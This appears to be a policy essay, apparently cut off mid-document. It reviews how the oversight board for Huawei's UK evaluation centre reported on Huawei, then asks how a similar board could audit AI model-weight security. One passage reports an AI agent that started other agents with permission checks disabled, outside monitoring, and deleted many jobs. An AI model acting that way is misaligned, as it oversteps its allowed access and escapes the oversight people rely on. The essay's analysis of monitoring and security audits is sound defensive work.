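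Better evidence may have existed in private. ISPreview noted that BT had previously claimed to have "a robust testing regime" covering equipment from all its suppliers. If so, BT, which had a seat on the Board, could have compared the suppliers, but neither BT nor the Board published such a comparison.

How much this matters depends on the reader's question. An operator could use the reports to decide how carefully to isolate its Huawei base stations. But they offered almost no help in judging whether British networks would be safer with a different supplier, apart from the argument that a Chinese company carried political risks that others didn't.

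### A hidden backdoor

Guo Ping also claimed that the 2019 report "confirms" that there were no backdoors in Huawei's technology, but he cited no passage about them. Tom's Hardware, covering the same report, wrote in its headline that somebody could put a backdoor in Huawei's software without anyone noticing. The closest the report came to supporting Guo's claim was the NCSC's belief that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects HCSEC had identified, which is a much weaker claim. Huawei's media statement quoted that belief accurately.

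Tom's Hardware was closer to the truth. Its warning was based on the Board being unable to verify that the source code HCSEC reviewed was the code running in Huawei's equipment. HCSEC might well have missed a backdoor that existed only in the binaries. Even if the two matched perfectly, its analysts could have missed a well-disguised flaw in the source code, as GCHQ had admitted from the beginning.

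A search that finds no backdoor is stronger evidence that none exists when the analysts were more likely to find one. As an invented example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a product has a backdoor, and that the analysts would have a 30% chance of finding it. The probability that a backdoor exists and they miss it is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%, and the probability that none exists is 90%. If the analysts find nothing, the reader's new estimate should be 7 ÷ (7 + 90), or about 7.2%, only slightly below 10%. If they had a 90% chance of finding a backdoor, the same result would lower the estimate to about 1.1%.

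The Board never published anything that would let readers estimate the chance that HCSEC would have detected sabotage, and that chance must have been low for binaries that HCSEC could not match to source code. The absence of known sabotage was therefore weak evidence that there was none. The evidence for ordinary defects does not have this problem, because finding a defect is enough to show that it exists.

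Testing was only one of the safeguards. Network design was also supposed to limit the harm a backdoor could do, which is sensible when one doesn't fully trust the equipment. So when the Board wrote in its early reports that "any risks" had been sufficiently mitigated, that conclusion depended largely on safeguards outside HCSEC, which the Board did not oversee.

### The warning that took two years

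The timing of the Board's criticism is the most serious reason for doubt.

| Year | Inside the arrangement | The Board's published conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HCSEC described disorder in how Huawei built its software, and Huawei rejected the findings | Risks sufficiently mitigated (May) |
| 2017 | Huawei resent the missing source code; the NCSC discovered the problem with the old operating system | Risks sufficiently mitigated (July) |
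| 2018 | The chairman wrote to the National Security Adviser about the builds; HCSEC studied the 4G base station | Only limited assurance (July) |
| 2019 | The NCSC waited for a credible plan | Only limited assurance; the Board disclosed the 2016 dispute (March) |

The 2017 report's main text was apparently much gloomier than its summary. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board recalled that the report had described two significant problems, incomplete source code and builds that Huawei could not repeat, and had explained that these limited any assurance the Board could provide. The official summary on the UK Government's website mentions none of this, and gives only the conclusion that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks were sufficiently mitigated.

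So anyone who read past the summary of the 2017 report could apparently have found what made news in 2018, but few people did. The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn* presents the 2018 report as an escalation after three reports that had found the risks mitigated. Commsrisk, whose readers work in the industry, called it the first report not to give Huawei's technology a clean bill of health. Both described the reports' headline findings accurately, but a reader who relied on either would have thought the problem was new.

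There are some reasonable excuses. Strictly speaking, the favourable sentence was about whether HCSEC had done its job, which it had. The evidence also got worse between the two reports. In 2017 the Board knew of two problems and had Huawei's agreement to send the code again by December. By July 2018 it knew that four products from different parts of the company had the same build problem, and the NCSC had found critical components whose support was about to run out. In 2018 the NCSC gave "the repeated discovery of critical shortfalls" as its reason for being less confident. It takes time to establish that shortfalls are repeated, and it would have been rash for an agency to accuse a company of systematic failure after one disputed report.

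The second excuse conflicts with the Board's own reasoning. In 2018 the Board wrote that it could offer only limited assurance until HCSEC could trace the code it had examined to the programs operators were using. It did not say that this limit depended on the number of products affected or on the other problems. HCSEC could not do that tracing in 2017 either, so the headline should have been less favourable that year.

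The same argument applies to earlier years. HCSEC had been trying to show binary equivalence since 2011 without much success, and Huawei's headquarters had probably been sending incomplete code for years. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in both 2015 and 2016 that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* gives that conclusion directly after a passage in which the Board drew "considerable confidence" from Ernst & Young's finding that HCSEC was independent, which had no bearing on whether the analysts had the right code.

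The Board cannot blame Huawei for the delay either. The company's rejection of HCSEC's findings in 2016 may have made consensus difficult, but GCHQ had the right to decide. Either the NCSC was not yet convinced by HCSEC, although it repeatedly called the centre's expertise world-class, or it was convinced and accepted a favourable summary anyway. Perhaps it wanted to keep Huawei's cooperation while the company was sending the missing code. That bargain would have been defensible for the engineers, who got the code three months early, but poor for the public, who did not know about it.

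The delay probably harmed public understanding more than it harmed the networks. HCSEC was reporting flaws directly to the operators throughout, and the Adviser received the full report, so the delay misled only those who depended on the summary.

A reader in July 2017 could have learned from this that the Board's specific admissions were more reliable than its general conclusions. Nobody on the Board wanted to announce that headquarters had been sending only part of the code, while "sufficiently mitigated" was a judgement all its members could accept.

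### The contract that limited the NCSC

In its last report, the HCSEC Oversight Board raised a different doubt when it complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. That freedom to choose was one of the main answers to worries about Huawei's ownership of the centre. If Huawei, or a customer with something to hide, could keep a product off the list, HCSEC's skill and honesty would not help with that product.

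The Board insisted that neither contracts nor "negotiations" should unduly constrain the NCSC. The word "negotiations" suggests that somebody was renegotiating terms at the time. These talks could have involved HCSEC's contracts with the operators that used it, or Huawei's transfer of HCSEC in November 2020 to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, to free it from American sanctions.

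Another passage in the same report suggests a disagreement about HCSEC's future. Ahead of the new telecoms security law, the Board's government and industry members, whom the report distinguishes from Huawei, had "reiterated" that it was crucial for HCSEC to keep functioning properly. Plausibly, Huawei was reluctant to commit to paying for the centre until it knew what the law would require, and this left the NCSC unable to order some of the work it wanted. The Board published too little to confirm this.

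The yearly audit covered the planning of HCSEC's test programme, but none of the four problems that Ernst & Young reported for 2020 was about the NCSC losing control over the choice of products. The auditors may have decided that a contractual dispute was outside their scope, or the right person may have signed the plan even though the NCSC would have preferred a different one. Readers who relied on the audit for evidence of independence would have missed the most important threat to it that year.

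The Board still concluded that HCSEC provided "effective, independent oversight". That may have been right if the restriction affected only one or two products, but the Board did not say how many products the NCSC had been unable to choose, or whether HCSEC had examined them since. The Board deserves credit for disclosing the problem in a report that Huawei's members also had to agree to. Huawei's only recorded commitment was that HCSEC would continue on the existing model for 2021.

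## What changed after the reports?

In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Board's reports do not seem to have led to the ban. The Board had given only limited assurance for two years by then, but in January 2020 the government had decided to let Huawei stay, even though it already knew about the defects. Between the two decisions, the United States tightened its sanctions on the company.

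### Limits without a ban

On 28 January 2020 the government finished a review of the telecoms supply chain, and the NCSC advised operators to limit their use of "high risk vendors". One limit was a 35% cap on such a vendor's share of an operator's 5G access network, the part that connects phones to the rest of the network. In July 2019 the government had estimated Huawei's share of Britain's mobile access networks at 35%. The cap would have stopped Huawei's national share from growing much, but operators that relied on it heavily would have had to reduce their use of it.

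Operators could use a high risk vendor's equipment only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to control the risks. The NCSC had agreed only one such plan, with Huawei, and called HCSEC a fundamental part of it. HCSEC was therefore one of the reasons operators could keep buying from Huawei, even though it had exposed the company's bad engineering.

By January the NCSC also knew about HCSEC's findings from 2019, including the critical fixed-access flaws, which the public would not read about until September. It still thought the existing strategy was the best way to manage the risk. The reports may have helped justify the limits, but the British government had considered Huawei a higher risk since the company first supplied British operators, long before the Board existed.

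### What the sanctions changed

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. This did less damage than it might have because in most cases the restrictions covered only products with more than 25% American content, Huawei had stockpiled parts, and HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary, could design replacements. HCSEC began to examine the altered products late that year, and the NCSC expected to cope with them.

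On 15 May 2020 the United States changed the rule so that HiSilicon could no longer fill the gap. For example, a factory in Asia that made a base station processor designed by HiSilicon now needed an American licence to deliver it to Huawei if the design software or the factory's machines came from controlled American technology. This applied even if the chip had no American parts. American tools were so common in the industry that the NCSC did not think any supplier could make Huawei's own chips without breaking the rule.

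The NCSC considered four things that might happen next. Huawei could ignore the rule, but said it would not, and the NCSC thought the United States was unlikely to relent. Otherwise, Huawei would have to use other companies' standard processors or find a way to make chips without American technology.

Using standard processors meant rebuilding products around chips they had not been designed for. The Board's evidence mattered here because the NCSC wrote that Huawei's "historical software engineering does not give us confidence" that it could do this safely. Making chips without American technology would normally take decades. If Huawei tried to do it in a couple of years, it would rely on new, untested tools, which HCSEC would have to examine along with the products. The NCSC did not think HCSEC could recruit enough people for this, and even a larger team might never have become confident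 in the equipment.

The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned in response to the new rule. Much of what the NCSC knew about defects in the older equipment would not apply to the redesigned equipment.

The NCSC could probably have reached the same conclusion without the Board's reports, although they made the argument stronger. If the Board had praised Huawei's engineering, the NCSC might have been more optimistic about the standard processors, but it also expected the United States to block that option if Huawei succeeded. Unknown chipmaking tools would have been a problem whichever company used them.

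The treatment of fibre broadband is better evidence that facts other than the Board's findings decided the policy. Britain had three major suppliers of mobile access equipment but only two for fixed networks, Huawei and Nokia. Excluding Huawei would have left Nokia as the only established supplier, so the NCSC proposed letting operators keep buying Huawei's altered fibre equipment for a short period, though it admitted that it could not guarantee control of the extra risk. Yet the critical flaws that HCSEC found in 2019 were in fixed-access products. If the Board's findings had decided the policy, Huawei's fixed equipment would probably have been at least as likely to be banned as its mobile equipment.

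The government also went further than the NCSC's published analysis. The NCSC said its strategy would continue to cover the Huawei 5G equipment already in use. It considered removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks and concluded that this would be far riskier than keeping it. It did not discuss the plan the government announced on 14 July, which was to remove Huawei from 5G alone over seven years.

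The UK government gave its reasons for the 2027 date two years later, in its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*. It said that by 2027 there would no longer be enough good spare parts from before the sanctions. It also expected 5G to matter more by then and alternative suppliers to be more reliable. These are sensible reasons for an end date, but they don't rule out that ministers also wanted to satisfy the US government.

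In its 2020 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it "has had no input into those decisions". That may be true of the Board as a body, but it is a little misleading. The Board's chairman ran the NCSC, whose analysis cited the Board's reports as evidence of poor quality.

### HCSEC and the Entity List

The sanctions also affected the people checking Huawei's products. HCSEC was part of Huawei UK, which the United States had added to the Entity List. In 2019 the listing sometimes delayed or prevented the purchase or transfer of testing tools and equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that HCSEC still kept to its schedule that year, but warned that the altered products would require more work on hardware, which might reduce the number HCSEC could examine.

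The US rule of May 2020 was a much bigger threat. The NCSC understood it to mean that Huawei could no longer send HCSEC affected equipment, or the designs and binaries that analysts needed, which would have stopped the British from inspecting Huawei.

The NCSC worked with Huawei on a way around the US Entity List restrictions. On 1 November 2020, Huawei moved HCSEC into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which existed only to run HCSEC and was not on the Entity List. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only way to keep HCSEC running. Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* described the new company as an intermediary "to circumvent the US embargo".

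The transfer did little to change who controlled HCSEC. Huawei's Chinese parent company still owned it indirectly, and the Board said that the rules protecting its independence had not changed. The transfer also did not make redesigned products easier to understand. When the NCSC advised against those products, it assumed that a move of this kind would succeed, so HCSEC's legal trouble cannot have been the main reason for the July decision.

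The Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products to HCSEC because the NCSC had told them to stop buying many of these products.

### From advice to law

Until 2021 the government could only advise operators to follow its policy on Huawei. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* let ministers designate a supplier as a national security risk and order operators to restrict their use of it. In early 2022 the government consulted Huawei and 35 telecoms companies about using these powers. In October it designated Huawei and issued an order, called a designated vendor direction, to all 35 companies. The government included some companies that did not use Huawei, to stop them from starting.

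| Date | What the direction requires |
|---|---|
| From 14 October 2022 | No new Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what is already there |
| After 28 January 2023 | No Huawei equipment in mobile access networks that could serve certain sensitive sites |
| After 31 July 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of each 5G access network |
| After 31 October 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of each full-fibre or similarly fast access network |
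| After 31 December 2023 | No Huawei in the core functions of any network |
| After 31 December 2025 | No Huawei high-capacity transmission equipment in network cores |
| After 31 December 2027 | No Huawei in 5G networks |

The government first proposed January 2023 as the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core. According to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), some operators replied that this would rush the work and seriously disrupt service to millions of customers. The government gave them until the end of 2023 and required two progress reports. Under Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*, the communications regulator gathers information to help the government check that operators comply. By October 2026, only the last deadline in the table was still to come.

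Since April 2023, operators may not use Huawei equipment in 5G networks if the support period for any individual component has ended. The Board had complained for years about a problem of this kind, the old operating system on Huawei's circuit boards. The government first proposed to apply the rule to every network, then limited it to 5G after operators objected that they had safely managed unsupported equipment in older networks for years. The operators had a motive for saying this, since they would have to pay for replacements, but the Board had also thought that careful network design reduced the danger.

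### HCSEC's role under the direction

The direction lets operators keep Huawei equipment in some networks, including older mobile networks and, up to the cap, fibre networks. The government wanted HCSEC's testing to become compulsory for equipment that the direction does not otherwise prohibit. The UK government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* said that operators could not use such equipment unless they had first provided it to HCSEC.

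Operators worried that sending everything to Banbury would delay emergency patches, and one respondent said the plan would put a heavy burden on HCSEC. The final version is less strict. Since April 2023, operators have needed an evaluation, normally by HCSEC, before they use the equipment. The minister can choose another method if HCSEC can no longer do the evaluations, or if sending it equipment installed before October 2022 would be disproportionate. Operators can also install emergency patches before an evaluation, as long as they limit the risk and the minister agrees to continued use.

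The UK government said that "currently no other vehicle provides a comparable level of risk mitigation". It expected operators to do the evaluations themselves if HCSEC failed. This would be a poor substitute unless Huawei gave each operator the same source code access it had given HCSEC.

HCSEC's legal position was nevertheless stronger. Operators had been free to ignore the centre, but the law now required an evaluation, and HCSEC was the government's default choice to carry it out. The requirement has no end date, so it will still apply to Huawei's remaining equipment after 2027.

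After the evaluation, the operator must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under the direction, it is acceptable if the equipment is at least comparable in quality and security to equivalent products from other manufacturers. HCSEC's findings alone cannot show that a Huawei product meets this standard, though operators may have their own test results for other suppliers' products.

### One set of findings, opposite conclusions

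The direction gives six reasons for acting against Huawei:

- China carries out cyberattacks against Britain, and Huawei is based there.
- Chinese law can force companies and their employees to help the state.
- Huawei's products are badly engineered.
- American sanctions have made them harder to check and possibly less reliable.
- Britain is likely to become dependent on Huawei.
- Taken together, these risks are much greater than those from other suppliers.

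The Board's reports are the main evidence for the third reason. The direction cites all four from 2018 to 2021 and quotes the finding of "no overall improvement" in 2020. It omits the "sustained progress" that Huawei had highlighted from the same report, though the passage the government quoted was closer to the Board's overall conclusion.

Huawei told the government in 2022 that its products already faced more scrutiny than anyone else's. The HCSEC Oversight Board had similarly argued in 2020 that finding defects was a sign that the system was working. Yet the UK government used the Board's repeated findings of "limited assurance" to justify the direction. Skadden noted in 2019 that American officials could also use the Board's findings to support their warnings.

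The reports showed that Huawei's software was bad and that British inspectors were good at finding out how bad it was. People who wanted a ban could therefore cite the poor software, while people who wanted Huawei to stay could cite the inspectors' skill. The Board never said how much risk was too much, so its reports could not settle whether to ban Huawei.

Huawei's best reply was that the government could not show its products were worse than other suppliers'. In response, the government relied on the combined effect of all the risks rather than a comparison of products, and several of those risks had nothing to do with the code. That is a reasonable basis for a national security decision, but it means even excellent engineering might not have kept Huawei in the 5G network.

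The reports made the engineering part of the dispute easier to judge, because anyone could read about the duplicate copies of OpenSSL and the fake safe functions. That made them useful for holding the government to account, even though it had decided mainly on other grounds. Readers still had to take the government's word about what the Chinese state might do. Huawei also complained that ministers had offered no evidence that the sanctions had made its products less reliable, and the direction says only that they "may have".

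It is harder to tell whether the reports persuaded anyone. Most of the operators that commented in 2022 accepted the security case and argued about deadlines and definitions. But they had known about the policy for two years, and many had been receiving HCSEC's findings directly, so they might well have responded the same way if the Board had published nothing.

### No report after 2021

The report of June 2021 appears to be the last that the government published. Its legal direction of October 2022 cites nothing later.

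In 2023 the Telegraph reported that Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary, had decided not to publish the Board's next report. City A.M. repeated the story and added that HCSEC was still working in Banbury, but it said it was unclear whether anyone was still writing reports. The responsible department did not immediately comment, and Huawei declined to. It is also unclear whether the Board still meets.

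Some details of the story are doubtful. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* dates the decision to 2021, but a report covering that year could not have been finished until 2022. The Board's terms also gave the decision to the National Security Adviser, not the culture secretary. Dorries may have persuaded the Adviser, or the government may not have followed the terms closely.

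Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, asked why the reports had not come out, and a source close to the Telegraph suggested that ministers had "let Huawei off the hook". That suggestion assumes the missing report was bad for Huawei. A report showing that Huawei had finally improved would have been just as awkward for the government, which spent early 2022 consulting on a direction that cited poor engineering as one reason for it. The report may also not have been finished.

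## What could a similar board examine and publish about AI model weights?

HCSEC could test a Huawei base station in its laboratory for weeks, and even break it, without disrupting anyone's phone service. A board for AI developers could not test the security of model weights that way, because the same file can be well protected at one company and easy to steal from another. The board would have to examine the company that holds the file: which employees can open it, which machines have a copy, which suppliers and data centres have access, and what has changed recently.

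Findings about a company go out of date faster than findings about a product. A release of base station software stays the same until Huawei replaces it, so HCSEC's verdict on a release remained valid for as long as operators used it. An AI developer may change its permissions and software every day, so a clean inspection in March is weak evidence that its systems are secure in June. Testing a developer's live network is also riskier than testing a product, because an examiner who tries to break in might interrupt a training run or leave behind a new vulnerability.

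The British government vetted HCSEC's analysts, but a board for model weights would also have to examine how the developer vets its own engineers. An engineer with the right access can copy the weights without exploiting a software flaw.

A set of weights is a single identifiable thing, which makes part of a similar board's job easier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a few physical sites whose security another party can verify, so that outsiders can monitor how the model is used.

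That would suit an examiner, but developers don't necessarily work that way. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was offering its best model both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An inspection might have to cover some of those companies too.

### RAND's five levels

Weights can be safe from a bored teenager and wide open to a foreign intelligence agency. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues built RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, around this point. They proposed five security levels (SLs) and defined each by the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

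- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional criminals who spend a modest effort on any one target
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: the same agencies' top-priority operations

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the report lists 38 routes of attack and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A developer at SL3 should stop a criminal gang but might lose its weights to a state that made a serious effort.

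People still use the scale, but the 2024 definitions were hard to audit. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND had tied some levels to existing government standards. SL3, for instance, included the rules American contractors follow when holding sensitive government information, or an equivalent. Two documents from 2026 go much further.

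RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls, adapted from a large American government catalogue. The controls address the 31 attack routes that the researchers considered highly feasible, and RAND thinks a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. An auditor who can't directly check whether a company "resists cybercrime groups" can still check these controls one by one.

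At the top of the scale, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attack with up to $1 billion and the effort of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Their central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated zone inside a network with no outside connections. It contains only the machines that must handle weights directly, and they run only code tested and signed in advance. Each enclave stays at one site, and hardware at its edge limits how fast data can leave.

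The speed limit matters because it slows theft and because an examiner can measure it directly, unlike a promise to resist spies. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the enclave can send out 10 million bits per second. A thief who had beaten every other defence would still need 1.6 million seconds, or about eighteen and a half days, to send out the whole file. The thief could shorten this by compressing the file, or avoid the limit by carrying a disk out.

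The SL5 document is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It also shares a weakness with the Banbury centre, because Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, approve the company's secure buildings. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

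### What developers claim

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, staff sign in with physical security keys, privileged users must log in again every hour, and the network limits how fast data can leave. The company said it aimed to stop most non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target it, the ten or so other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

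A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This includes any engineer with the right permissions, though most readers would take "sophisticated" to mean unusually skilled. Anthropic's claim therefore seems to fall short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post by attacksurfaceai, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which looks a little generous.

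Before May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. That month, Anthropic extended it to all sophisticated insiders, in what the company called a minor revision. It also brought ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, into force the same month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The change may have been reasonable, but a company that can revise its standard just before meeting it is in effect assessing itself. A board could at least tell readers plainly what the standard covers and when it changed.

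Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it by the security blog rud.is, says the company kept the same limits and stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic also expected the problem to get harder, because developers are adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to misuse their models.

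This is far from what Anthropic recommends for the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, the blogger thezvi reports that the recommendation names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

OpenAI has said more about containing its own models than about thieves. In August 2026 it announced stricter controls for Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. SecurityBrief Asia reported that these controls included stronger protection and encryption for weights. OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra* (2026), confirmed the model's dangerous abilities and said that stronger safeguards were needed during development.

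OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company disconnects entire research clusters from the internet so that models can't get out. This also makes it harder for a thief to send weights out, so weight security and containment overlap.

Even a developer that encrypts its model weights has to decrypt them somewhere to run the model. Readers therefore need to know how many machines can access the unencrypted weights, who controls those machines and how well.

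Other developers make vaguer claims or none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework that promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". It scored the framework 0% for numerical security thresholds because "extremely difficult" can't be measured.

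### What outsiders check now

Anthropic said in February that it had tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit tests whether a company's controls worked over several months. But claiming broad alignment with a standard is weaker than claiming to have passed an audit, and these standards were not written specifically to prevent the theft of model weights.

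When Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025, it gave all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). No outsider reviewed the Huawei reports' omissions on behalf of readers.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. As of August it had not requested one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

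OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the four organisations can receive source code, unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This access is arguably broader than HCSEC's. But the tasks ITPro describes are about whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. An assessor could do all of them well without learning whether a thief could copy the weights.

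### How the Huawei methods carry over

HCSEC's work began with source code. Part of an AI developer's security is also defined in code, because modern companies often describe their networks in text files that software uses to set them up. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require this for all its new production infrastructure. An examiner could read these files to see which machines can connect to each other and who can change them. HCSEC had to take custody of Huawei's secrets to do its job, but this examiner would have the advantage of never needing to hold the weights.

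But configuration files would not show a lot of what matters to weight security, such as engineers approving each other's access requests without reading them, or a contractor sharing a password. The examiners would have to interview staff, read access logs and visit data centres, and they would depend more on people's honesty than HCSEC did.

Binary equivalence has a partial counterpart for model weights. HCSEC wanted proof that the code it had read was the code running in British networks, and a weights examiner would want proof that the documented protections are actually operating. Reading only the design would not have revealed one failure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on its models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters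 and the record of what they would have caught.

For individual computer chips, there is a technique called remote attestation that resembles binary equivalence quite closely:

1. The examiner approves a particular program and records its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program's contents.
2. When a machine starts, the chip calculates the fingerprint of whatever program it has loaded.
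3. The chip signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The examiner checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If someone has changed the program, even by one character, they won't match.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware that enforces custody of the weights could let countries verify each other's promises about who uses a model. Chips aren't good enough for this yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that manufacturers assume nobody will physically attack the chip. They also warn that a thief could get data out by combining operations that the chip allows individually. Even perfect chips could attest only to the machines that the examiner knows about, and no method proves that there isn't a second copy of the weights somewhere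 else.

The closest equivalent to HCSEC's repeat testing for weights is to hire people repeatedly to try to break in. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to have various outside teams simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company had fixed by its August report, according to rud.is.

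Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake weights as bait for intruders. A board could likewise ask an outside team to try to steal a harmless file the same size as the real weights, and count how often the team succeeds and how often anybody notices. The results could show how much the defenders miss, a question HCSEC's reports left open.

The counts would be small, though. If a team tried four times in a year and failed every time, its chance of success on each attempt could still be around a half. A team with a 53% chance on each independent attempt would fail four times in a row about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four failures would also be weak evidence of how a state agency with a bigger budget and fewer rules would do.

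A component inventory would work well for AI companies too, and Anthropic planned one for its software in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that companies keep a list of suppliers, ranked by how critical each one is. But the most useful list would cover every system that can read the weights unencrypted. When HCSEC looked for copies of OpenSSL in one base station, it found 70 full ones. A copy of the weights left on a forgotten test machine would be far more serious.

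AI agents should be on the list too. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believed the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but had no monitoring record to check. The deletion was apparently an accident and had nothing to do with stealing weights, but it shows how a company can fail to list something that has access to its most sensitive machines.

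Tracking repairs is the closest match to HCSEC's work with Huawei, since a board could log each weakness, set a deadline and check the fix. But it is hard to choose when to start measuring. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't authorized to use, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. But the flaw had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of them. Nobody took any weights, but those weeks would have mattered more to a thief than the 90 minutes. A board should publish both how long a weakness existed before anyone found it and how long the repair took.

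### A specimen page

The following table comes from a yearly report on a made-up company, Example AI. **Every figure and finding in it is invented.** The board chose to collect figures on one control, a rule that a second employee must approve each use of a system that can read unencrypted weights.

| Item | What the board would write | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | We are fairly confident that Example AI would stop criminal groups. We are not confident that it would stop a state agency or one of its own engineers. | Now | Names the attacker, not the route |
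| Access | We chose which systems to examine. We asked for 64 sets of records and received 61. | Now | Helps readers judge the report and is of no use to a thief |
| Second approval | 92% of systems able to read unencrypted weights met the rule, up from 84% last year. | Now | Does not identify the exceptions, and we have tested a separate limit on sending data out of them |
| Repeat findings | Of 26 weaknesses that the company closed last year, 4 had returned. | Now | Shows whether repairs last, without saying what broke |
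| Repair times | Half of the serious weaknesses had existed for at least 74 days before anyone found them. Half took at least 19 days to repair, and the slowest took 140. | Now | Describes past performance |
| Incomplete list | The company's own list had missed 5% of the systems that could read the weights. | After repair | A thief would look for systems that nobody is watching |
| Break-in exercises | Outside teams got a decoy file out in 2 of 5 attempts. The company noticed one of the two. | After repair | Tells a thief that an attack would probably work |
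| A particular weakness | Test software left temporary unencrypted copies of the weights behind. | After repair | Tells a thief what to look for, but also tells other developers what to check |
| Operating details | Names and locations of systems, staff who can approve access, alarm settings, the exact limit on outgoing data | Never | Useful to a thief even after every known weakness is gone |

The 92% figure depends on which systems the board counts. Example AI listed 240 systems, of which 231, or 96%, met the rule. The examiners searched the network themselves and found 12 more, none of which met it, so the true share was 231 of 252, or 92%. Readers of the Huawei reports could never calculate such a share because they didn't have the total.

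A high percentage can still be misleading, because a thief needs only one system. The 21 systems that failed the rule could be worse for Example AI than 100 failures at a company where each system holds only a small piece of the weights. So people who have seen the 21 systems must make the overall judgement, and they should be free to make it harsh even when the percentage is good. The specimen also avoids the phrase "limited assurance", which means something different to accountants.

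Publishing findings only after repair would give the developer an incentive to leave problems unfixed, since that would keep the findings secret. The board could address this by stating the age of each withheld finding without describing the problem, for instance "one finding from 2025 remains unpublished because the company has not finished the repair".

The board could also reveal weaknesses by withholding results. If it published the results of break-in exercises immediately when the defences held but delayed them when the defences failed, a thief could infer from a missing result that the last break-in had succeeded. The board should publish all exercise results after the same delay, say six months, and wait longer only if a repair is unfinished.

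The board should also report on the same items every year, so that readers can easily see when something has been left out. The Huawei board's thinner 2021 report left readers unsure whether the board had less to report or had omitted things.

### One developer and one prize

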